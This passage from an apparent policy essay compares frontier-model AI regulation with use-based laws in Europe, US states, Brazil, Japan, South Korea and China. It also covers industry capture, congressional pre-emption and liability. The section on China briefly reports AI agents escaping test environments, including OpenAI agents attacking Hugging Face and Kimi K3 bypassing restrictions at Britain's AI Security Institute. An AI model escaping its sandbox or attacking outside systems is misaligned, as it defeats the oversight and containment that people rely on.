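In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Sacks still held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Some of these companies could gain from lighter rules, just as Anthropic could gain from rules that its rivals struggle to meet. Sacks disputed the report, and the White House had given him ethics waivers.

Andreessen Horowitz also has close links to government. Sriram Krishnan left the firm to become a White House adviser on AI. Sutton, McHugh and colleagues report in *Rahm eyes Anthropic's IPO windfall* that Scott Kupor, once the firm's managing partner, is vice chair of the White House's task force on super intelligence. These moves resemble those of Jade Leung and Paul Christiano, who joined government testing bodies from the frontier side. If such moves are evidence of cultural capture, they are evidence of capture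 by both camps. But each official probably held their views before taking the job.

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, accused AI chief executives of wanting regulation that would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He called them the "Bootleggers" in an alliance with "Baptists", borrowing the terms from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed that preachers and illegal sellers of alcohol both had reason to support laws against selling it. Andreessen was an investor in those start-ups and sat on the board of Meta, the leading American developer of open models.

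People can also disagree with their own company. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposed much state regulation of AI. A year later, OpenAI was endorsing state bills.

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is whether policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's. But developers of closed models, developers of open models and venture investors want different laws, so someone who alleges capture has to say whose interest the policy served. Britain moved toward the closed-model developers' framing in 2023, and the Trump administration's early policy was closer to what the investors wanted. Neither choice proves capture, since a government that picks between rival proposals will always please somebody in the industry.

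The division among AI companies also weakens the idea that officials adopted the frontier framing because they had no alternative. American senators heard a different one from IBM on the day Altman testified. Kwak thought powerful opponents could protect regulators from absorbing one industry's view, and in AI those opponents include other AI companies and their investors.

But officials who hear both industry framings can still have a narrow choice. The two camps argued over whether the law should cover models or uses, and neither prioritized changing who owns the industry. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) makes a related complaint from the left, rejecting Trump's opposition to regulation but warning against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

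## Which governments regulated AI without a frontier-model category?

Governments were writing rules on uses of AI well before IBM recommended such rules to the Senate. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law that sorted AI systems by purpose, and in 2022 China began to regulate particular online services. After the frontier debate started in 2023, Colorado and Japan passed AI laws without a frontier category, and Brazil's Senate approved a bill that deals mainly with uses. South Korea passed a law that combines rules on uses with a frontier category.

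### The European Commission's 2021 proposal

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set detailed requirements for high-risk systems. It would have imposed only transparency duties for some other systems, such as telling people that they were talking to a machine, and no new duties for most systems.

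The Commission classified systems as high-risk by their purpose, and its list included hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and border control. A program that ranked job applicants was high-risk whether it ran on a simple statistical model or a large neural network. Before selling it, the provider would have had to assess its risks, check its training data, document how it worked and make human oversight possible. Importers, distributors and organisations using the system would have had duties too. According to *The EU's New Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, fines could reach €30 million or 6 percent of annual turnover, whichever was higher. Both figures are double the maximum for developers of general-purpose models under the final Act.

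The scheme worked badly for models without a particular purpose. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020. One customer might use it to rank applicants and another to write adverts. The first customer could have become the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for documenting training data that only OpenAI had seen.

Member states noticed this gap a year before ChatGPT came out. Their November 2021 redraft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an article on general-purpose AI, which stated only that selling such a system did not by itself bring it under the Act. A year later the Council proposed extending some high-risk duties to these systems. So when the frontier vocabulary appeared in 2023, European legislators were already looking for a way to cover general-purpose models. The Act's later category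 of systemic risk used some of that vocabulary, but legislators had identified the problem it addressed on their own.

### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first broad American state law on high-risk AI, but it never took effect. It aimed to prevent discrimination by systems that played a substantial part in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It would have required organisations using these systems to have risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments.

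Colorado legislators postponed the start of the state's AI law from February to June 2026. Government Technology reported that public-interest groups objected to further delay, saying it would reward "intransigence" in their negotiations with corporate groups. Elon Musk's xAI then challenged the law in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026.

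Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May. The new law applies regardless of the model's size. Its test is whether an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer, in the words of Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services as the areas it covers.

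Colorado's new law drops the impact assessments. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026), it mainly keeps the requirements for notice to consumers, record-keeping and human review. These duties fall on developers and deployers from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them. The state's attorney general has until the same date to write rules on what companies must disclose.

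The law also voids contract clauses that would protect a company from the cost of its own discriminatory use of these tools (Holland & Knight, 2026). A tenant-screening company could not, for example, make landlords pay for discrimination that was the company's own fault. This provision strengthens the law and partly answers the complaint that use-based rules let the makers of a tool escape responsibility.

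Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewriting to worries about overregulation, reflected in both the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and Europe's decision to delay parts of its own Act. Nobody seems to have argued that Colorado should drop these duties to focus on frontier models.

### Brazil's bill and Japan's act

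Brazil's bill also sorts systems by risk. The Senate's version, approved in December 2024, bans systems of "excessive risk", such as autonomous weapons, and sets stricter rules for uses such as medical diagnosis and border control, according to Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil*. It covers developers and deployers, with fines up to 50 million reais (about $8 million) or 2 percent of revenue, according to FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?*. It also sets extra duties for general-purpose and generative systems that pose a "systemic risk". The phrase is the EU's, but the Brazilian text ties it to effects on fundamental rights and has no compute threshold.

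The bill is not yet law. In August 2026, TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* reported that a committee of the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, had been waiting months for its rapporteur's opinion. The Chamber had not held the vote planned for 27 May or set a new date. If the Chamber changes the bill significantly, the Senate will have to vote again. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act* explains that the government also had to submit a separate bill in December 2025 to create the supervisory system, because only the executive may propose new administrative structures.

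Japan considered a frontier law and decided against it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that in early 2024 the Japanese government signalled a preference for strong regulation. A working group of the governing party drafted a bill that would have required developers of designated frontier models to test them and report on them. The law that parliament passed in May 2025, the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), has no such category. It is mostly about developing and using AI, and it sets up a strategic headquarters within government and requires a national AI plan.

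Under Japan's AI act, Japanese businesses that develop or use AI must cooperate with the government's measures, but the act has no penalties. Officials can give guidance to a company that doesn't comply and can publish its name, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. Public embarrassment may matter more to a Japanese company than a modest fine, though it will deter few companies that don't care about their reputation in Japan. The act is light on frontier models and no stricter on everyday uses, and people harmed by AI in Japan have to rely on older laws.

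### South Korea's two triggers

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as recruitment and loan screening. Companies that offer these systems must allow human intervention, keep records of their safety measures and have a plan to protect users. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), they must also "make efforts" to assess effects on fundamental rights, which is weaker than a requirement to assess them.

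A separate article applies to systems above a compute threshold, which the science ministry set at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Their operators may have to manage risks throughout a system's life and report to the government. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can come under both sets of rules. A frontier model adapted to screen job applicants would probably come under both.

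Korean officials said they had considered overseas rules, including the American figure of 10<sup>26</sup>, when choosing the threshold. They called the safety duties a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). South Korea may have been the first country to pass such a law by itself, but the EU's duties on general-purpose models had applied since the previous August.

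The threshold's legal status is a little uncertain. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) reports that the final decree omits the safety provisions in earlier drafts, but the ministry and several law firms say otherwise. The Act itself uses training computation as a trigger and leaves the number to the decree, so South Korea is a mixed case even if the number changes.

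Companies asked the ministry to suspend the duties. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry refused but agreed to postpone fines. The fines will start in January 2027 and are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000) per violation, a fiftieth of California's maximum. The ministry's other powers matter more. According to AlgeriaTech (2026), it can already inspect companies, order corrections and suspend a service that it considers a safety threat.

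### China's rules on services

Chinese regulators began with online services. Since March 2022, companies that recommend content by algorithm have had to let users turn off personalised recommendations and register algorithms that could influence public opinion. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023, requiring providers to label realistic fakes. In July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and other agencies published measures on generative AI. These apply to services offered to the public and exclude models that a company develops but does not offer publicly.

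Under China's 2023 measures, a company that offers a chatbot is responsible for what the chatbot produces. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, the regulator decides whether a major chatbot can launch. China therefore has something like the licensing Altman asked the US Senate for, but officials use it largely to control what chatbots say. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* describes the earlier rules as focused on content safety, algorithms and data protection.

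China's newest rules for AI services, on human-like interaction, took effect on 15 July 2026. Five agencies issued them, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules respond to fears that people, particularly children and older adults, will become emotionally dependent on AI companions. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that regulators narrowed the rules after the December 2025 draft, leaving out customer-service bots and productivity tools. They therefore cover a companion app built on a small model but not a far more capable model sold only as a coding assistant. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the company providing the service is liable for breaches.

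| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who has the duty | Enforcement | Frontier category later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposal, 2021 | Purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring | Mainly providers, with some duties on importers, distributors and users | Fines of up to €30 million or 6% of turnover | Yes, in the final Act |
| China's service rules, 2022–2026 | Type of service offered to the public | Service providers | Registration, security assessments and liability | Partly, in agent policies and a draft export list |
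| Colorado, 2024 act and 2026 replacement | Automated tools used in consequential decisions | Developers and deployers | State attorney general, from January 2027 | No |
| Japan, 2025 act | AI development or use in general | Businesses, with a duty to cooperate | Guidance and public naming, no penalties | No; an earlier draft had one |
| Brazil's Senate bill, 2024 | Level of risk, mostly by use | Developers and deployers | Proposed fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of revenue | Partly, through duties on systemic risk |
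| South Korea, in force 2026 | High-impact use, or 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | Developers and deployers | Inspections, corrective orders and suspension; fines from 2027 | Present from the start |

### A choice of framings, but not independence

These laws show that governments had alternatives to the frontier framing. The European Commission and China's regulators wrote their first rules before anyone had pressed that framing on governments, so they cannot have rejected it. Colorado, Japan and Brazil's Senate acted after the Bletchley summit, so they are better evidence that officials could hear the framing and still regulate differently.

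Officials also had a more detailed alternative than IBM's testimony. A British official planning the Bletchley summit could have read a complete draft of a European law on uses of AI, which legislators had debated for two years. But the draft barely addressed models that could help someone build a weapon. For officials worried about that risk, the alternatives were much less developed.

A government's choice may also depend on what it can regulate. Neither Colorado nor Brazil has a frontier developer, whereas Britain has Google DeepMind in London. Officials in Brasília cannot easily inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, but they can tell a local bank how to use software. A legislator who accepted everything Altman said about catastrophe could still write a law about lending because they could enforce it. These cases would be better evidence of independence if we knew that the governments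 had doubted the developers' warnings.

Industry also influenced rules on uses of AI. xAI sued to stop Colorado's law, although xAI's owner had supported California's strict frontier bill, SB 1047. Colorado replaced its law with a lighter one after companies objected, much as California had moved from SB 1047 to SB 53. In Brazil, senators caused controversy by leaving social media algorithms off the list of high-risk systems. If weak laws are a sign of capture, several of these laws show it too, so the frontier framing alone can't explain the weakness.

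The EU, South Korea, Brazil's Senate and now China have all adopted some version of the frontier-model category. It is hard to tell whether they did so because rules on uses of AI left a gap, as EU governments found in 2021, or because officials copy one another. South Korea's threshold is good evidence of copying, but only of the number itself. An official could decide on other grounds that a threshold was needed, then sensibly borrow a foreign one to spare companies from two sets of calculations.

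### Why China is the hardest test

China is the most informative case because it has leading developers and still began by regulating services. If concern about frontier risk came mainly from Silicon Valley's influence, Chinese officials should have been slow to share it, because they had their own developers and a political rivalry with the United States.

Chinese regulators came to share much of the developers' framing of frontier risk. China's AI safety framework recognises that an advanced system might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. These are similar to the dangers Shevlane and colleagues wanted to test for. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, and told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from bad behaviour. China is also preparing a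 mandatory national standard on agent safety.

Some of this looks like a response to events. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, warned about frontier models escaping test environments and attacking outside systems. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face in July. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

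Friendship with American developers is an unlikely explanation. Chinese state media attacked Amodei and Altman's call in September for slower development. *China Daily* called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and *Global Times* accused Anthropic of wanting "regulatory monopolies", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The Chinese government was preparing for loss of control over AI while its newspapers made these accusations.

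China's view of frontier risk may not be fully independent of developers' framing. Its government signed the Bletchley Declaration, the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and Chinese researchers read the same papers as researchers elsewhere. Chinese officials could also be influenced by Chinese companies. Warnings about American models are also useful to a rival government, whether or not it believes them.

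China's clearest frontier category appeared on 16 October 2026, in a draft list of technologies that companies would need permission to export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft covers the core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model)
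- a place in the global top ten on some measure, such as performance, safety or volume of use

The compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is the same as in Biden's executive order and California's SB 53. No Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest were at about a fifth of it, so it had no immediate effect. The threshold of 2 trillion parameters did, because four models had passed it. It suited Chinese developers' practice of building very large models and using only part of the network for each task. If Chinese officials did copy the American threshold, they also saw that it would miss their own industry's best models.

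ChinaTalk connects the figure to the commerce ministry's statement that it had consulted international practice. But the ministry's full answers, in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), show that it was talking about export controls in general, including those on solar and biomedical technology, so the remark is weak evidence about where the figure came from. The ministry also said it had listened to the main companies before publishing the draft, which may help explain why open-source releases would get automatic licences and why selling access to a model over the internet would need no licence.

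The draft also has a different purpose from the frontier laws in California and Europe. Exporting the weights or source code of a model above the thresholds would require a licence, but the export list would not require developers to test the model for safety before releasing it at home. The ministry mentioned misuse and keeping AI under human control, but ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property and the separate controls on hacking tools as mainly protecting state security.

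Meanwhile, China has continued to make rules for AI services. In December its industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard that would stop humanoid robots from encouraging emotional dependence, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). China still has no national AI statute, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November. The planning agency says future legislation will regulate important applications and also set safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026).

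Chinese officials have accepted much of the developers' account of the danger but not their remedy. They rely more on state standards and security assessments than on safety frameworks that companies write themselves, and they have not adopted Amodei's proposal to put independent monitors inside developers. This makes it harder to argue that a government that takes frontier risk seriously must adopt the rules American developers prefer.

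## Has attention to frontier risk displaced rules on everyday uses?

China kept making rules for AI services after it drafted a frontier category, so a government can do both. Critics say that elsewhere, attention to frontier risk has pushed everyday harms aside. To show this, they need to identify a rule on everyday uses that legislators would have adopted, or at least considered, if they had paid less attention to frontier models. The lack of a law on hiring software isn't enough evidence, because such a law can fail for other reasons, such as opposition from employers.

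In a convincing case of displacement, a committee might have enough votes to pass a bill on tenant screening, but the chair gives its place on the calendar to a frontier-risk bill and never reschedules the tenant screening bill.

### How frontier rules could displace others

The most obvious constraint is legislative time. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the two representatives split it up. By mid-September none of the pieces had reached the House floor. Congress clearly has little time for AI bills, but the frontier bill hadn't reached the floor either, so it can't have taken floor time from anything else.

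Expertise is also scarce. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a Politico journalist who called Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander". If that is even partly true, his work on frontier models takes time away from software that decides benefit claims. The effect should be smaller among the lower-ranking officials who enforce employment or data protection law, because they don't need to know how to run a hacking test.

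A bargain could also displace rules on everyday uses. Developers might accept federal duties on frontier models in return for a law that pre-empts (overrides) state AI rules, including those on everyday uses. This route is the easiest to check because the exchange has to appear in the text of a bill.

Language habits could narrow what officials think about. An official who uses "AI risk" only to mean weapons and loss of control may stop thinking of an unfair loan decision as an AI risk.

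### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

When critics talk about distraction, they usually mean this effect of language. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords gave policymakers a similar warning, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

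*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether each supposed effect of talking about human extinction happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it drew attention away from present harms. Critics say, for example, that the talk increased hype and investment, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms.

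In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the psychological part of the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

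In all three studies, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

| Effect of reading existential-risk headlines | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
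| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. Only one figure in the table, a drop of 0.42 in how much people thought immediate harms would matter, supports the idea of distraction. It just missed significance (adjusted p = .051) and disappeared in the larger repeat. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

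This result is good evidence that alarming headlines don't make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses, but it is weak evidence about governments. The participants were members of the public who read five headlines once, whereas an official may hear the same framing for years from people they respect. Participants could also give both dangers high ratings, whereas a committee that spends time on one bill has less time for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

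### The European postponement

The European Union at first seems to be the critics' strongest example. Under the AI Act, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned. Duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply the same day. But legislators postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

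The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025. To Vima's *EU delays high risk AI rules to 2027 after tech pushback*, which draws on Reuters, says the proposal followed pressure from major technology firms. A Commission official insisted that "simplification is not deregulation".

The official reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies were late in finishing the technical standards, which companies needed in order to know what counts as adequate data governance or human oversight. AlgeriaTech, which quotes a European Parliament press release giving this reason, also lists industry lobbying and worries about competitiveness among the causes.

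The Commission's original proposal suggests that the official reason was at least partly sincere. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. The Commission could therefore have started the duties earlier, an option it had no need to include if it only wanted to give companies more time. The Council, which represents national governments, preferred fixed dates, and the Parliament's committees later agreed.

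Neither the late standards nor the lobbying has an obvious connection to frontier risk. The code of practice for general-purpose models was finished in July 2025, when the standards for high-risk uses were still unfinished, and officials may have put the frontier first. But the standards would probably have taken longer in any case. Outside experts wrote the code for a small number of companies, while the standards had to cover everything from documentation to cybersecurity for systems used in policing, exams and health services.

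Attention to frontier models may instead have protected the general-purpose duties from a similar delay. Technology companies had fought those duties as well, and by the summer of 2026 it would have been awkward to postpone them. That would explain why the general-purpose duties weren't delayed, but not why the rules on everyday uses were. Legislators hadn't lost interest in uses either, since the same package banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

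### Britain's missing bill

Britain invested early in frontier testing and has no general AI law, but this does not show that frontier risk displaced rules on everyday uses, because the bill the government promised was itself about frontier models. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* reports that a draft was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024, and that about 20 months after the promise there was still neither a bill nor a consultation.

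The UK government's programme for the next session of Parliament, announced in May 2026, didn't include an AI bill. According to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), it instead offered "sandboxing powers", which would let businesses try out new products, including AI, under controlled conditions. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson who conceded only that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient".

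In October Narayan said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports his reasoning that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer she quotes, thought this was an overstatement. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit, which is different from a ban. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that by December the government wanted an international agreement first, through its 2027 G20 presidency.

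Britain has neither a frontier AI law nor new rules on everyday uses. For everyday harms it relies on older laws on data protection, employment, product safety and online safety, which regulators were already enforcing. If attention to frontier risk had displaced rules on uses, Britain should at least have a frontier law. A general reluctance to legislate on AI explains the absence of both better than displacement does.

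The government's language gives the critics more evidence. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement around four guardrails, listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Humans should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve science and medicine while staying out of the hands of bad actors. The list does not mention AI that decides who gets a job or a loan. Burnham was reacting to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and to a briefing from the AI Security Institute, so his choice of subject was reasonable. But the institute was set up to measure dangers of this kind, so its briefings are unlikely to cover unfair lending.

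### Safety research as a reason to wait

A respected testing institute also makes it easier for a minister to put off legislation, because the government can say it is already acting. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument, using a distinction from legal scholar Tim Wu's study of file-sharing networks and copyright law. Wu distinguished technologies that help a company avoid an existing rule from those that help it change upcoming rules. He thought companies did the latter mainly by lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that AI safety techniques can also do this.

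Model evaluations are their main example. A developer says that its tests are rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, so its voluntary safety framework is reliable. It also says that the science of testing is too young for binding law. Governments, companies and universities then pay for more research, which makes the tests look more credible and strengthens the case for the voluntary framework. OpenAI called risk evaluation "nascent" in comments to the US government in 2023. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, Dario Amodei wrote that the field's immaturity was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

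The two claims are compatible, though, because a test can be good enough to guide a company that can revise it next month and still be too unreliable to put into a statute. Yew and Judge document the arguments companies made, but they don't show that legislators gave way because of those arguments. They also don't say that the techniques fail to protect anyone, or that companies are necessarily insincere about the techniques.

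SB 1047 was also a frontier bill, so here voluntary frontier regulation may have helped to displace compulsory frontier regulation, and rules on hiring or lending were not involved. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, describes a similar pattern in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. It says the US government had been persuaded to let industry expertise lead its approach to AI, and that much of the industry then fought even SB 1047's narrow requirements.

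Yew and Judge do have one example that involves rules on uses. Google urged European officials to prioritise privacy-enhancing technologies, which limit who can see personal data. It said this would make it hard to show compliance with the data requirements for high-risk uses in the 2021 draft of the AI Act. But Google was talking about privacy, and the draft came two years before the frontier framing reached governments.

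Another of their examples shows how a developer's language can reassure officials. Documents from the European Parliament's archive unit stated that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, "ensures" that the model will follow them, which no training method can guarantee. An official who believed the claim might well see less need for human oversight, although the documents don't show that anyone dropped a safeguard.

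### California and other states

Several American states have tried to write rules on both frontier risk and everyday uses of AI, so they have had the most opportunity to let one displace the other. California passed its frontier law, SB 53, in September 2025. A year later, it enacted laws on AI in employment and on AI auditing within the same month. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that covers AI in employment, consumer systems and services for young people. The governor signed it after the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked him to veto it.

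The association's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. The association wants a single national standard, so it has a reason to make state activity look overwhelming, and many of the bills may be minor. Even so, a legislature that passes a frontier law and an employment law a year apart seems to have time for both.

Attention to frontier risk could still have had a subtler effect. California's employment law, for example, might have been stronger without SB 53. But the clearest retreat from rules on everyday uses, in Colorado, followed complaints about overregulation, not a shift of attention to frontier models.

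### Bargains in Congress

Federal pre-emption is the most serious threat to state rules on everyday uses of AI, and the early attempts at it were unrelated to frontier safety. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws.

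Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that many policymakers have come to believe that removing safety rules will win a race for AI dominance and so make their country more secure. That belief could explain this kind of policy without any influence from frontier developers. Someone who holds it will oppose state rules on both frontier risk and everyday uses, as the administration did. It fought Utah's frontier bill, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's original AI Act as pre-empted where they conflict with federal regulation (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

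Supporters of pre-emption have also offered various concessions in exchange for it. The White House's March 2026 legislative blueprint paired it with protecting children, limiting electricity costs and respecting intellectual property, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports a plan to attach pre-emption to children's online safety bills. If frontier duties hadn't been available to trade, the administration would have offered something else.

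The Great American AI Act is the best test of the bargain because it offered duties on frontier developers in return for limits on state regulation. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and submit to outside audits every six months. For three years, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, but they could still have regulated how people use AI.

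The draft mostly exchanged state frontier rules for federal ones. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that Trahan's office named two other California laws that would be affected, neither of which is about catastrophe. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of the other require watermarks on AI-generated content. These two laws are the clearest American example of crowding out, although the draft never became law.

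The line between development and use could also have caused legal disputes. A state law that makes the developer of a hiring tool test it for bias regulates both how the tool is developed and how employers use it. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the three-year freeze in court. Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit* (2026) reports another complaint that the draft left out algorithmic discrimination, consumer fraud, deepfakes and the effects of AI on young people's mental health. The complaint is overstated on fraud, since the draft included tougher criminal penalties for it.

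People who worry about advanced AI did not unite behind the exchange. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's bipartisanship but opposed pre-emption because states would lose their safeguards against advanced AI. The AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions, also objected, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, names two technology trade associations among the draft's supporters.

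The terms have since moved in the states' favour. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, explicitly protects state rules for companies that use AI, and Trahan's November revision would also preserve state laws on developers that are more protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

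At a panel in early December, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's frontier bill, proposed that the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states keep authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, still wanted one national standard (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Trahan had not yet published the full text of her revision, so it was unclear who would decide whether a state law was more protective. A state law requiring bias audits of hiring tools could depend on who makes that decision.

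## What became of liability and of remedies aimed at market structure?

People harmed by AI can already sue for compensation under ordinary law. California, for example, holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and that rule covers AI developers. Liability therefore applied in 2023 without any new action by officials. If attention to frontier risk displaced liability, legislators must have weakened these rules or passed up a chance to strengthen them. Most structural remedies, by contrast, need a government to act first.

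### How liability differs from testing

A government test can find only the dangers that officials thought to test for, while a court can deal with harm that nobody foresaw. Liability also costs a company more when the damage is greater. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, which is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53.

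The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company a reason to keep looking for problems after it has passed a test. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, examines a bill that would have given certified developers legal immunity. It argues that these developers would have little economic reason to do more than the certificate required.

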